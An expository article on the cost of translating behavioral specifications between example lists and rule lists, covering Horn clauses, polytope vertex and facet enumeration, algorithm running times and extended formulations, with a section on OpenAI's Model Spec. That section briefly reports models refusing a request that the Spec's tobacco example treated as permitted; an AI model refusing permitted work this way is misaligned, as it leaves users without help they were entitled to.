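# The cost of translating behavioral specifications between exemplar lists and rule lists

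## Exemplar lists, rule lists and what a translation between them costs

A behavioral specification is a statement of what a machine, program or person may do. There are two basic forms. An *exemplar list* consists of examples of permitted behavior, usually with a stated method for deriving other permitted cases from them. A *rule list* consists of constraints, and a behavior is permitted only if it satisfies all of them. Court precedents and recorded demonstrations are close to exemplar lists, while statutes and engineering limits are close to rule lists. Many working documents combine the two. The forms suit different purposes, so people often want to translate one into the other. Researchers in geometry, logic, database theory and machine learning have studied the cost of doing so.

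### One specification written twice

For example, a ventilation unit might have two settings, a temperature in degrees Celsius and a fan speed. The manufacturer allows temperatures from 18 to 24 and fan speeds from 1 to 5. The rule list has four entries: the temperature is at least 18, the temperature is at most 24, the fan speed is at least 1, and the fan speed is at most 5.

The exemplar list also has four entries: (18, 1), (18, 5), (24, 1) and (24, 5), with the temperature written before the fan speed. The manufacturer adds one sentence saying that any weighted average of permitted settings is also permitted, provided the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The setting (20, 2) is permitted because it is the average of the four exemplars with weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/12. No choice of weights produces 25 degrees. Plotted on a graph, the permitted settings fill a rectangle, which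 is a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides). The rules correspond to its sides and the exemplars to its corners.

Without the added sentence about averages, the exemplar list permits exactly four settings, and a unit running at 21 degrees and fan speed 3, in the middle of the range, is in breach. Such a sentence is a *closure rule*, an operation that determines which unlisted behaviors an exemplar list also permits. It may add cases to the list but never removes any, and once it has added everything it can, applying it again changes nothing.

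A list of exemplars does not determine which closure rule to use. Kautz, Kearns and Selman, in *Horn Approximations of Empirical Data*, give a small example over four yes/no variables a, b, c and d, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. The exemplars are 1110, 0101 and 1000. The closure rule is intersection, which takes any two permitted assignments and also permits the one that has a 1 only where both have a 1. Intersecting 1110 with 0101 gives 0100, and intersecting 0101 with 1000 gives 0000. Further intersections add nothing new, so the list permits five assignments. Another possible closure rule is union, which puts a 1 wherever either assignment has one and which Strozecki (2023) uses as a textbook case in *Enumeration Complexity*. Under union, the same three exemplars generate 1111 and 1101, and the list permits neither 0100 nor 0000. Two readers who applied different rules to the same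 list would therefore disagree about four of the sixteen possible assignments. The closure rule is part of the specification, and a reader who is given only the exemplars has to choose one.

### Length, time and lost information

The tie at four entries is peculiar to specifications with two settings. Each further setting with its own range adds two rules but doubles the number of corners, so thirty settings need 60 rules and more than a billion exemplars. Growth of this kind, where the length of the translated list is exponential in the length of the original, is a *blow-up*. The usual contrast is with polynomial growth, such as n squared:

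| n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 900 | 1,073,741,824 |

At one entry per second, a person could read 900 entries in 15 minutes but would need 34 years to read the billion-odd entries beside them. Faster machines help very little, because doubling the speed only allows n to increase by one in the same amount of time.

Translating in either direction can make a specification exponentially longer. Kautz and colleagues proved this for yes/no specifications built from Horn clauses (rules of the form "if all of these hold, then that holds", or "these may not all hold together"). An exemplar list with a closure rule, which generates the remaining permitted cases from those listed, is never longer than a full list of them and may be shorter. Khardon gives an example in *Translating between Horn Representations and their Characteristic Models* in which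 three rules over four variables permit 11 assignments, and seven of those are enough to generate the other four by intersection.

Time is a separate matter from length. Any procedure that must write out a billion entries needs at least a billion steps, however efficient it is. To account for this, Johnson, Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1988), in *On Generating All Maximal Independent Sets*, measured running time against the input and the output together. They called their criterion polynomial total time, and it is now commonly called *output-polynomial time*. An algorithm meets it if there is some polynomial p such that, on every input of size n with C results, the algorithm finishes within p(n, C) steps. Strozecki points out that a bound in n alone would be of little use here, because it could hold only where the number of results was itself polynomial in n.

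By that definition, even a short translation can almost certainly be slow to find when the rule list may be any yes/no formula. The task is to list every assignment that satisfies the formula. Suppose an algorithm could do this within p(n, C) steps. We can run it on a formula of size n and stop it after p(n, 0) steps. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the complete list is empty, so C is 0 and the algorithm must already have halted without printing anything. If it is still running or has printed something, a satisfying assignment exists. Either way, we have learned quickly whether the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for answering that question would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false. Johnson and colleagues accordingly noted that no algorithm can list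 the satisfying assignments in polynomial total time unless P = NP.

Output-polynomial time is also a fairly weak guarantee. Strozecki observes that an algorithm can meet it and still deliver every result at the end, so a user who stops it early gets nothing. Johnson and colleagues therefore distinguished stricter standards. Incremental polynomial time requires an algorithm to find another result, or confirm that none is left, in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the results found so far. Polynomial delay requires the time between consecutive results to be polynomial in the size of the input alone.

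A translation can also lose information, because the target language sometimes cannot express exactly which behaviors the original permits. Suppose an exemplar list permits only the assignments 1110, 0101 and 1000. No set of Horn clauses can express this list, because any set that permits those three assignments also permits 0100 and 0000. The tightest Horn rule list therefore permits five assignments instead of three. A reader also cannot recover the original list from the rules because, as Kautz and colleagues remark, a list that had included 0100 from the start would have led to the same rules.

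Leaving entries out also loses information. An incomplete exemplar list forbids too much, while an incomplete rule list permits too much. Deleting (24, 5) from the ventilation unit's exemplars shrinks the permitted region to a triangle, so 23 degrees at fan speed 4 is no longer allowed. Deleting the rule that the temperature is at most 24 lets the unit run at 90 degrees. For safety limits, this difference probably matters more than the number of entries, and it is a reason to be wary of a rule-finding procedure stopped before it finishes.

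### Reasons to translate

One reason to translate anyway is that each form makes certain questions easy to answer. Rules are convenient for checking a particular case. The setting (25, 3), for example, fails a single comparison, whereas a reader who has only the exemplars must show that no weighted average of them gives that setting. Exemplars are often better for finding the best permitted option. If the value of a setting is a weighted sum of temperature and fan speed, the value of an average of corners is the same average of the corners' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Comparing the values of the four corners is therefore enough to find the best option. Kautz and colleagues proved a sharper contrast for abduction, the task of finding assumptions that would explain an observation. Abduction takes polynomial time with the exemplar list of a Horn specification but is NP-complete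 with the clauses, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Khardon gives much the same motive for studying translation: people find rules easier to understand, exemplars support faster algorithms for some kinds of reasoning, and one would like to have both.

Auditing is another reason, because exemplar lists are easy to misread. In each of 1110, 0101 and 1000, at least one of the variables a and b is 1. An auditor who tested the property "a or b" on these exemplars would find that it holds for all three and might approve it, but the closure rule also permits 0000, where the property fails. Auditors of rule lists have the reverse difficulty, because a rule may look sensible until someone writes down a case it permits.

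Finally, people who train a model on demonstrations need examples of the behavior they want. If the specification exists only as rules, a person or another model has to produce the examples from those rules.

### OpenAI's Model Spec as a mixed document

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance in it, which includes hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can override, rubrics of considerations to weigh in gray areas, and short sample exchanges that show how a principle applies. A typical sample pairs a compliant reply with a non-compliant one, often on a difficult request near a decision boundary. For example, when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model supplies it in the compliant reply but first demands an ethical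 justification in the violating one. OpenAI keeps such samples few and tries to pick the most informative.

This is recognizably a rule list with exemplars attached. However, the non-compliant replies show what is not permitted, and an exemplar list as defined above contains only permitted cases, so it has no counterpart to them.

The current version, dated October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company dropped most of the style rules and kept most of the remaining rules as adjustable defaults. The document still mixes rules and examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found many new examples but complained that the answers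 to many of them are overdetermined, so a reader learns little about the hard cases. In the rectangle analogy, such examples lie well inside the permitted region and add nothing to what the corners already permit.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) suggests that adding examples to a written rule helps little in practice. The experiment gave a language model the name and definition of a criterion, with or without a list of examples that did and did not satisfy it, and measured how much of the criterion the model recovered. In one version, covering 236 criteria, the definition alone yielded .046 bits and the definition with examples .048. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question.) The selection procedure had kept no examples for 131 of the criteria, which dilutes the average, but even if the entire gain came from the other 105, it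 would be less than a hundredth of a bit each. Across all versions of the test, no method of choosing or writing the examples did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. The experiment did not use the Model Spec's hand-picked samples, so the result may not hold for them.

OpenAI has also translated the Spec's rules into cases on a larger scale. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite of 596 prompts for 225 "focus areas", each a clause of the Spec (the version before October) that matters for behavior. Models helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed every one. The suite has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and Guo and Wolfe call the resulting view low-resolution. They also attached a short rubric to each prompt to settle in advance what compliance means in that case. In theory the Spec should be enough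 for grading, but the rubrics made the grading model more accurate even though it already had the full text of the rules.

Proponents of formal methods would like to remove that dependence, and *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) goes some way toward doing so. Its method extracts an inventory of rules from a model specification. Each rule has an authority level, a precondition that determines when it applies, and a postcondition that the model must then satisfy. The inventory is structured like a formal rule list, but the preconditions and postconditions are still English phrases, and the method keeps the specification's examples and definitions alongside each principle as context for interpreting it.

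The analogy with corners and clauses does not extend to English phrases. Under the averaging rule, arithmetic determines whether (20, 2) follows from the four exemplars, but no comparable procedure determines what follows from the tobacco example. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a request that OpenAI's models refused, although, according to the paper, the tobacco example in the Spec of the time was directly analogous. One could call the refusal an error or say that the models drew the analogy differently, and the Spec contains no closure rule that would decide between these descriptions.

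Rules in ordinary language are open in the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models can produce divergent outputs even from clearly written rules, because the ambiguity lies in how a reader applies them. It uses interpretive strategies from law to reduce that divergence. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats a policy as more ambiguous the more people would disagree about which concrete actions are consistent with it. On that view, what a policy permits depends partly on who reads it, which also matters when models turn written principles back into labels.

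The exact results about translation, for both polytopes and Horn clauses, assume a formal language and a fixed closure rule, which together determine whether a list permits any given case. Without that, one cannot say that two lists permit the same behaviors, and so cannot prove that the shortest equivalent list is exponentially long. A document like the Model Spec may well be hard to translate, but these theorems don't establish that, and only measurement can show how hard it is.

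## Numeric limits: corners and inequalities of a polytope

Numeric limits are the oldest of the formal cases and probably the best understood. If every rule about a machine's settings is a linear inequality and every setting has a finite range, the permitted region is a polytope. By the Minkowski-Weyl theorem, every polytope is both the set of points that satisfy some finite list of linear inequalities and the set of all weighted averages of some finite list of points. Translating between the two lists therefore loses no information, and the only drawbacks are the length of the resulting list and the time needed to compute it.

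The shortest exemplar list consists of the corners, because no corner is a weighted average of other permitted points and every other permitted point is a weighted average of corners. The shortest rule list has one inequality for each facet, plus some equations if the region is flat. *Vertex enumeration* finds the corners from the inequalities, and *facet enumeration* finds the inequalities from the corners. The numbers in the new list need not be much longer than those in the old one, as Kaibel and Pfetsch point out in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, so a large increase in total length can come only from the number of entries.

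People need both translations. Physicists who study Bell experiments usually start from corners, because each corner is a deterministic strategy and is easy to write out. The inequalities are harder to produce, according to *Facets and detection efficiency of prepare-and-measure correlations* (2026). Bremner (1997), in *On the complexity of vertex and facet enumeration for convex polytopes*, gives an example of the opposite translation. Ceder and colleagues modeled an alloy with linear constraints but did not know the objective function, so they listed all the corners and checked each for physical plausibility. In software analysis and neural network verification, the conversion is one of the main bottlenecks, according to Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026), in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*.

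### Duality

In general the two tasks are equally hard, because a program that does one can also do the other. The ventilation unit, with temperatures from 18 to 24 and fan speeds from 1 to 5, is an example. Let x be the temperature minus 21 and y the fan speed minus 3, which puts the middle of the permitted range at (0, 0). The four rules become x ≤ 3, −x ≤ 3, y ≤ 2 and −y ≤ 2. Dividing each rule by its right-hand side leaves 1 on the right and the coefficients (1/3, 0), (−1/3, 0), (0, 1/2) and (0, −1/2) on the left. These are the corners of a diamond, called the *dual* of the rectangle.

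The rectangle's corners become the diamond's sides in the same way. The corner (3, 2), which stands for 24 degrees at fan speed 5, gives the inequality 3x + 2y ≤ 1. Its boundary passes through (1/3, 0) and (0, 1/2), two neighboring corners of the diamond.

A program for vertex enumeration can therefore also find inequalities from corners. The user shifts the corners so that the origin is inside the polytope, reads each corner as the coefficients of an inequality, runs the program, and reads the corners it prints as coefficients again. The shift requires a point inside the polytope, such as the average of the corners. A user who has only inequalities can find one by linear programming, the standard technique for maximizing a weighted sum under linear inequalities.

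Bremner stresses that one direction can be much easier than the other for a fixed family of polytopes and a fixed algorithm, so duality does not make the two directions equally hard for a particular polytope.

### How long the other list can be

When n settings each range independently from −1 to 1, the allowed region is the *n-dimensional cube*, which has 2n inequalities and 2ⁿ corners. Its dual, the *cross-polytope*, has 2n corners, each with one setting at 1 or −1 and all the others at 0. The cross-polytope describes a shared budget, in which the settings' absolute values may add up to at most 1. With two settings, this takes four inequalities: x + y ≤ 1, x − y ≤ 1, −x + y ≤ 1 and −x − y ≤ 1. With n settings, it takes one inequality for every choice of signs, or 2ⁿ in total. A shared budget therefore has a short exemplar list and a long rule list, unless the rules use auxiliary variables.

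The cube is not the worst case. McMullen proved in 1970 that a polytope with m inequalities in n dimensions has at most

(m − ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ choose m − n) + (m − ⌊(n+2)/2⌋ choose m − n)

corners. Here (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For 20 inequalities in 10 dimensions, the formula gives (15 choose 10) + (14 choose 10) = 3,003 + 1,001 = 4,004. The cube with the same number of inequalities has 1,024 corners. By duality, the same formula limits the number of inequalities for m corners.

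| Dimensions | Inequalities of the cube, or corners of the cross-polytope | Corners of the cube, or inequalities of the cross-polytope | McMullen's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 4,004 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 40,060,020 |
| 30 | 60 | 1,073,741,824 | 459,823,234,112 |

Some polytopes reach the maximum. One example is the *cyclic polytope* with corners at (t, t², …, t²⁰) for 40 different values of t. It has 40,060,020 facets (Avis and Jordan, 2018, *Comparative computational results for some vertex and facet enumeration codes*).

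A polytope's rule list and exemplar list can also both be long. Suppose ten settings have independent ranges, as in the cube, while ten others share a budget, as in the cross-polytope. Combining two independent polytopes adds their inequality counts and multiplies their corner counts, so the rule list has 20 + 1,024 = 1,044 entries and the exemplar list has 1,024 × 20 = 20,480. For numeric limits, at least, a mixed specification can be far shorter than either list. One that gave rules for the first ten settings and exemplars for the other ten would need only 40 entries.

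McMullen's formula gives only an upper bound on the length of a translation, and the exact length is hard to compute in advance. Dyer and Linial independently proved that counting the corners from the inequalities is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can approximate the number in general unless RP = NP, which most researchers reject for much the same reasons as P = NP. This holds even when every coordinate of every corner is 0 or 1.

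### The double description method

Motzkin developed the first practical algorithm for vertex enumeration in his doctoral dissertation. His *double description method* adds the inequalities one at a time and maintains both lists for the region so far. Suppose that region is the unit square, where x and y each range from 0 to 1, and the next rule is x + y ≤ 1.5. The method then takes four steps:

1. Calculate x + y at every corner. The results are 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 2 at (1, 1).
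2. Keep the three corners that satisfy the new rule and discard (1, 1).
3. Find every edge that joins a kept corner to a discarded one. There are two, from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and from (0, 1) to (1, 1).
4. Add the point where each of these edges crosses the line x + y = 1.5. The new corners are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

The region now has five corners and five sides. The restriction to edges in step 3 excludes redundant points. For example, the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also joins a kept corner to a discarded one and crosses the line at (0.75, 0.75), but this point is only the average of the two new corners. Fourier described what amounts to the dual of this method in 1824, but his version keeps such redundant points. Bremner gives this as the reason Motzkin's method is useful for computation and Fourier's generally is not.

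*G-ORACLE* (2026) applies the same step to the design of energy systems, where planners want to see all the designs whose cost is close to the minimum. The method maintains an inner polytope, given by its corners, and an outer polytope, given by its inequalities. The point of the outer polytope farthest from the inner one is always a corner, so the method needs an updated list of outer corners each time it adds an inequality.

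The weakness of double description is that its intermediate lists can be much longer than the final one. For example, the same cut can be made in n dimensions, where each setting lies between 0 and 1 and their total is at most 1.5. The final region has n² + 1 corners: the origin, n points with a single 1, and n(n − 1) points with one coordinate at 1 and another at 0.5. With thirty settings, it has 901 corners. But if the method adds the limit on the total last, it first builds the whole cube, which has more than a billion corners, and then discards all but 31 of them.

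A different order avoids this. The rules that no setting is negative and that the total is at most 1.5 define a region with only 31 corners: the origin and the thirty points where one setting is 1.5 and the rest are 0. Each remaining rule caps one setting at 1, which removes one corner and adds thirty, so the list grows steadily to its final length of 901.

Bremner calls regions of this kind dwarfed polytopes. Bremner also constructed families of polytopes that have no good order. Whatever the order, some intermediate list grows faster than any polynomial in the combined size of the input and the final output.

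### Reverse search and degenerate corners

*Reverse search*, which Avis and Fukuda introduced in 1992, builds on the simplex method and constructs no intermediate polytopes. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, starts at any corner and moves along edges to better corners until it reaches the best one.

Suppose we want to maximize 2x + y over the five-cornered region from the last example. The values are 0 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 0), 2.5 at (1, 0.5), 2 at (0.5, 1) and 1 at (0, 1). The rule is to move to the neighboring corner with the highest value. From (0, 0) the route goes through (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), and from (0, 1) it goes through (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5). Together, the routes form a tree rooted at (1, 0.5).

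Reverse search starts at the root and explores this tree backward. At each corner, it checks where the rule would lead from each neighbor. It moves to a neighbor if the rule leads from there back to the current corner, and skips that neighbor otherwise. Starting from (1, 0.5), it moves to (1, 0) and then to (0, 0). There it skips (0, 1), because the rule leads from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). It reaches (0, 1) later, from (0.5, 1). The search visits every corner exactly once without recording where it has been, so it uses very little memory, and separate processors can explore separate branches of the tree.

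The real algorithm moves between *bases* instead of corners. In n dimensions, a basis is a set of n inequalities whose boundaries meet at a single permitted point. If exactly n boundaries meet at every corner, each corner has one basis and the polytope is called *simple*. The cube and the dwarfed polytope above are both simple. For simple polytopes, the running time is proportional to the number of corners times a polynomial in the number of inequalities and dimensions.

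A corner is *degenerate* if more than n inequalities meet there. At the tip of a square pyramid, for example, four sides meet in three dimensions, and any three of them determine the point. A corner where k inequalities meet can have up to (k choose n) bases. Programs reduce the number by perturbation, which means loosening each inequality by a different tiny amount so that the degenerate corner splits into several simple ones, but a great many bases often remain. The program lrs, Avis's implementation of reverse search, prints each corner only once, when it reaches the first of the corner's bases in a fixed ordering, as *lrsarith* (2021) explains, but it still has to visit all the other bases.

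After perturbation, the n-dimensional cross-polytope has 2 × n! bases for its 2n corners. In three dimensions, it is an octahedron and has 12 bases for 6 corners, which is harmless. In ten dimensions, it has 7,257,600 bases for 20 corners. Allamigeon and colleagues timed lrslib, the library version of lrs, on a single processor core. It listed the 1,048,576 corners of the 20-dimensional cube in 55 seconds but took 4,287 seconds (about 71 minutes) to list the 20 corners of the ten-dimensional cross-polytope.

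### Inputs that defeat each method

In the 1990s Avis, Bremner and Seidel examined whether any known method runs in output-polynomial time on all polytopes. Bremner concluded in his thesis, which includes much of this joint work, that none does. Double description fails to run in output-polynomial time on dwarfed polytopes if it processes the input in a bad order, and on Bremner's later families whatever the order. Methods that move between bases fail on some families because every possible perturbation produces a number of bases that grows faster than any polynomial in the combined size of input and output.

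Another group of algorithms works through faces of every dimension, from corners and edges up to facets. These algorithms can take too long even on a simplex, the generalization of the triangle and the tetrahedron. A 30-dimensional simplex has only 31 corners and 31 facets, but every subset of its corners determines a face, so it has 2³¹ faces, or more than two billion. A known algorithm lists all the faces of any polytope in output-polynomial time, but this does not help someone who wants only the corners, because the output that bounds the running time includes every face.

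Some families are hard for all the main types of algorithm, but many others are hard for one type and easy for another. The thirty-dimensional dwarfed polytope is simple, so reverse search easily lists its 901 corners in any order of the rules. Reverse search is slow on the cross-polytope, but the cross-polytope is *simplicial*, meaning that every facet has only as many corners as there are dimensions. Bremner, Fukuda and Marzetta gave an output-polynomial algorithm for finding the corners of simplicial polytopes.

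Their algorithm solves the hard direction by repeatedly solving the easy one. Suppose we have the five inequalities of the cut square but have found only the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Facet enumeration on these three gives a triangle with the sides x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1. The last is not one of the original rules, so we use linear programming to maximize x + y under those rules. The maximum is 1.5, and the program returns a corner where x + y reaches it, say (1, 0.5). We add this corner to the list and repeat until every inequality from the partial list also follows from the original rules, at which point no corner is missing. The method is fast if facet enumeration is fast on every partial list, as it is for simplicial polytopes.

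Users often cannot tell in advance which algorithm suits their input. Deciding from the inequalities whether a polytope has a degenerate corner is NP-complete, although deciding this from the corners takes only polynomial time. Avis and Jordan advise users to learn something about their polytope but concede that they can learn little from the input file.

### Running times

Avis and Jordan compared lrs with four programs based on double description. The table shows five of their test problems and four of the programs, each running on one processor. For normaliz and porta, it gives the time for the faster of their two arithmetic modes.

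| Problem | Input | Output | lrs | cddr+ | normaliz | porta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutahedron | 1,023 constraints | 3,628,800 corners | 37 minutes | over a week | 17 minutes | over a week |
| Cyclic polytope | 40 corners | 40,060,020 inequalities | 2.6 hours | over a week | failed | failed |
| Correlation polytope | 71 constraints | 3,149,579 corners | 5.7 hours | over a week | 4.2 days | 1.2 days |
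| Sensor network | 91 constraints | 2,787,415 corners | over a week | over a week | 2.2 days | 8.6 hours |
| Cut polytope | 368 constraints | 32 corners | 20 days | 17 days | 1.6 days | no output after 57 days |

Output length is a poor predictor of running time. The cut polytope has by far the shortest output, but it took lrs longer than any other problem lrs finished, because its 32 corners have 4.8 billion bases, about 151 million each. Running times also differed widely among the four double description programs on the same inputs, and Avis and Jordan suspect that the programs insert the inequalities in different orders. The common advice had been to use double description on highly degenerate polytopes and pivoting (moving between bases) on the rest. The results support the advice on pivoting but cast some doubt on using double description for highly degenerate polytopes, especially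 when many processors are available. A parallel version of lrs solved the cut polytope in about 42 minutes on 1,200 cores.

In the early 1990s, one problem from materials science had taken both lrs and an early version of cddr+ more than a month. By the time of these tests, each needed less than ten minutes. The newer measurements by Allamigeon and colleagues show no similar speedup, despite a decade of newer hardware. On one core, lrslib needed 2,959 seconds for the permutahedron with 3,628,800 corners, compared with 2,230 seconds for lrs in the older tests. The processors and settings were different (the newer tests switched off turbo mode), so the program has not necessarily become slower.

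### What is settled and what is open

If the number of dimensions is fixed, vertex enumeration takes polynomial time. Chazelle's algorithm takes time proportional to m^⌊n/2⌋, and McMullen's bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, since the output can be that long. The time grows as m² for a machine with four settings and as m¹⁵ for one with thirty, so the result is of little practical use for the larger machine.

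When the number of dimensions can vary, output-polynomial algorithms exist for simple polytopes, simplicial polytopes, and polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. For the last kind, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2008) note in *Characterization of the Vertices and Extreme Directions of the Negative Cycles Polyhedron* that a simple backtracking search is enough. The search sets the first coordinate to 0 and uses linear programming to check whether any permitted point remains. If one does, a corner remains too, because the points with that coordinate at 0 form a face of the polytope. The search then moves on to the next coordinate, and later returns to try 1 in place of 0. Every branch it follows leads to a corner, so the delay between corners is polynomial, even though estimating the number of corners is hard.

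A full description of an unbounded region must include the directions in which it extends forever as well as its corners. Suppose a staffing rule requires two shifts to have at least one worker between them and sets no maximum. With x and y as the staffing levels, which need not be whole numbers, the rules are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 1. The only corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and averaging them produces only the line segment between them. Khachiyan and co-authors proved that listing the corners of unbounded regions is NP-hard, so no output-polynomial algorithm for it exists unless P = NP.

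Boros and colleagues extended this result to unbounded regions whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. Their proof turns a Boolean formula into a network of weighted one-way links, then turns the network into a set of inequalities. Each corner of the resulting region corresponds to a negative cycle, a closed route through the network whose weights add up to less than zero. Some short negative cycles are obvious from the construction. Any other negative cycle must run through the entire network, and one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast way to check whether the region has corners besides those from the obvious cycles would therefore also be a fast way to check whether the formula is satisfiable.

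The argument fails for polytopes, which are bounded. To extend to them, it would have to apply to the task of listing the corners and directions together. But this construction has so many directions that an algorithm has plenty of time to find the corners while listing the directions, and Boros and colleagues show that it can produce the combined list in incremental polynomial time.

No one has settled whether vertex enumeration for all polytopes is possible in output-polynomial time. Kaibel and Pfetsch listed the problem as open, and *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) still described it that way. In October 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues described a more basic question as open: whether a complete list of corners always has a short proof that it is complete. An output-polynomial algorithm would imply that it does, since anyone could check a list quickly by running the algorithm.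 A specification that gives every setting a finite range falls under this open case, and the hardness result for unbounded regions does not apply to it.

One missing corner proves that a list is incomplete, but completeness is difficult to prove. Kaibel and Pfetsch report that checking whether inequalities and corners describe the same polytope is equivalent to enumeration, up to polynomial factors. A slightly more general problem, deciding whether a rule list permits anything that an exemplar list forbids, is known to be hard. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) restates a theorem of Freund and Orlin that a fast method for this problem would imply P = NP, even if the rules describe only a cube. Deciding the reverse, whether the exemplars permit anything that the rules forbid, requires only testing each exemplar against each rule. When someone checks a finished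 translation, the exemplars have usually passed that test already, but it is unknown whether this makes the first question easier.

In practice, users can often certify a list anyway. Allamigeon and colleagues rely on the fact that a list of corners is complete if and only if every linear objective reaches its maximum at one of them. Their checker uses the bases found by reverse search to divide up the possible objectives and confirms, mostly by counting, that none is left uncovered. It ran 1.7 to 50 times faster than the enumeration. They verified the checker in the proof assistant Rocq, apart from the covering criterion, which they proved on paper. The certificates contain an entry for every basis, so they are not short in the sense of the open question. Certifying the 20 corners of the ten-dimensional cross-polytope takes more than seven million entries.

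*Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) needed exact corner lists for 154,626 polytopes in four and five dimensions. A fast program with rounding errors proposed the corners, because double description in exact arithmetic, though reliable, would have been slow. An exact calculation then checked whether every edge from each proposed corner led to another corner on the list. If every edge does, the list is complete, because for any corner one can choose an objective that only this corner maximizes and reach it from a listed corner by following edges that increase the objective. If the list for the cut square omitted (0.5, 1), the check would fail at (1, 0.5), because one of its two edges leads to the missing corner. Where a corner was degenerate or the check failed, the calculation used exact double description.

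## Shorter descriptions with auxiliary variables

The blow-up in the previous section often depends on a restriction that is easy to overlook, namely that the rules may mention only the original settings. Take the shared budget, in which the absolute values of n settings may add up to at most 1. With the settings alone, it takes 2ⁿ inequalities. Now add a new variable yᵢ for each setting xᵢ and use these rules instead:

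- xᵢ ≤ yᵢ and −xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every setting
- y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ ≤ 1

A combination of settings is permitted if some choice of values for the auxiliary variables satisfies all the rules. Describing n settings this way takes 2n + 1 rules, so twenty settings need 41 rules instead of 1,048,576.

The two lists permit the same settings because the first line keeps each yᵢ at or above the absolute value of xᵢ. For the settings (0.3, −0.5), we can choose y₁ = 0.3 and y₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.8. For (0.7, −0.5), the new variables add up to at least 1.2, so the rules forbid these settings.

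The new variables are *auxiliary variables*, and a description that uses them is an *extended formulation*. In *Lifting for Simplicity*, Fawzi, Gouveia and colleagues (2020) count only 2n inequalities for this example, because they require the yᵢ to add up to exactly 1 and equations do not count by convention.

An extended formulation describes a polytope in more dimensions, and the original region is its shadow. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that a shadow can have far more sides than the polytope that casts it. The extra sides appear as we remove the auxiliary variables one by one. To remove y₁, we combine each of its lower bounds, x₁ and −x₁, with the limit on the total, which gives x₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ ≤ 1. Removing y₂ turns these two limits into four, and after n steps there are 2ⁿ.

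Auxiliary variables can help even when the rule list and the exemplar list are both long. The permutahedron, one of the test problems in the previous section, consists of all weighted averages of the possible rankings of ten items. It has 3,628,800 corners and 1,022 facets. *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization* (Kaibel, 2011) describes it with 100 auxiliary variables, one for each pair of item and rank. Each variable is the share of the total weight that puts that item at that rank. The only inequalities require that no share is negative, and equations make the shares for each item, and for each rank, add up to 1. With thirty items, this description needs 900 inequalities instead of more than a billion.

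### Weights for exemplar lists

Any exemplar list with the averaging rule has an extended formulation of the same length. We give each exemplar a weight and require that no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and the weighted average equals the case in question. Only the first requirement uses inequalities, one per exemplar. Kaibel calls this formulation the trivial extension. The four-dimensional cross-polytope has 16 facets, but its trivial extension needs only eight inequalities.

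A program can therefore test whether a case is permitted by searching for suitable weights with linear programming, without computing a single facet. The program lrs took 2.6 hours to list the facets of the 20-dimensional cyclic polytope with 40 corners, but testing one point takes only a linear program with 40 weights and 21 equations. (The method relies on averaging. Lists of characteristic models, which the next section covers, use intersection and need a different test.)

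If no suitable weights exist, the same linear programming calculation can produce an inequality that every exemplar satisfies and the case violates. For the ventilation unit at 25 degrees and fan speed 3, one such inequality is that the temperature is at most 24. Users can therefore obtain individual rules when a dispute arises, without computing the full list.

Auxiliary variables are less useful for turning a short rule list into a short exemplar list. Fawzi and colleagues show that the dual of a shadow is a slice, so the cube, as the dual of the cross-polytope, is a slice of a polytope with only 2n corners. These corners can be the 2n points that have one setting at n or −n and all the others at 0. The slice then contains only those averages in which the two points for each setting have a combined weight of exactly 1/n. Thirty settings need 60 points instead of more than a billion. But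 a setting of 30 is far outside the permitted range of −1 to 1, so the listed points are not permitted and could not be used as demonstrations.

### Questions that still need a full translation

An extended formulation is enough for optimization. If the value of a case is a weighted sum of its settings, a linear program can maximize it directly, with zero weight on the auxiliary variables. The same calculation can test whether a proposed rule follows from the description. The rule follows if the maximum of its left side does not exceed the limit on its right.

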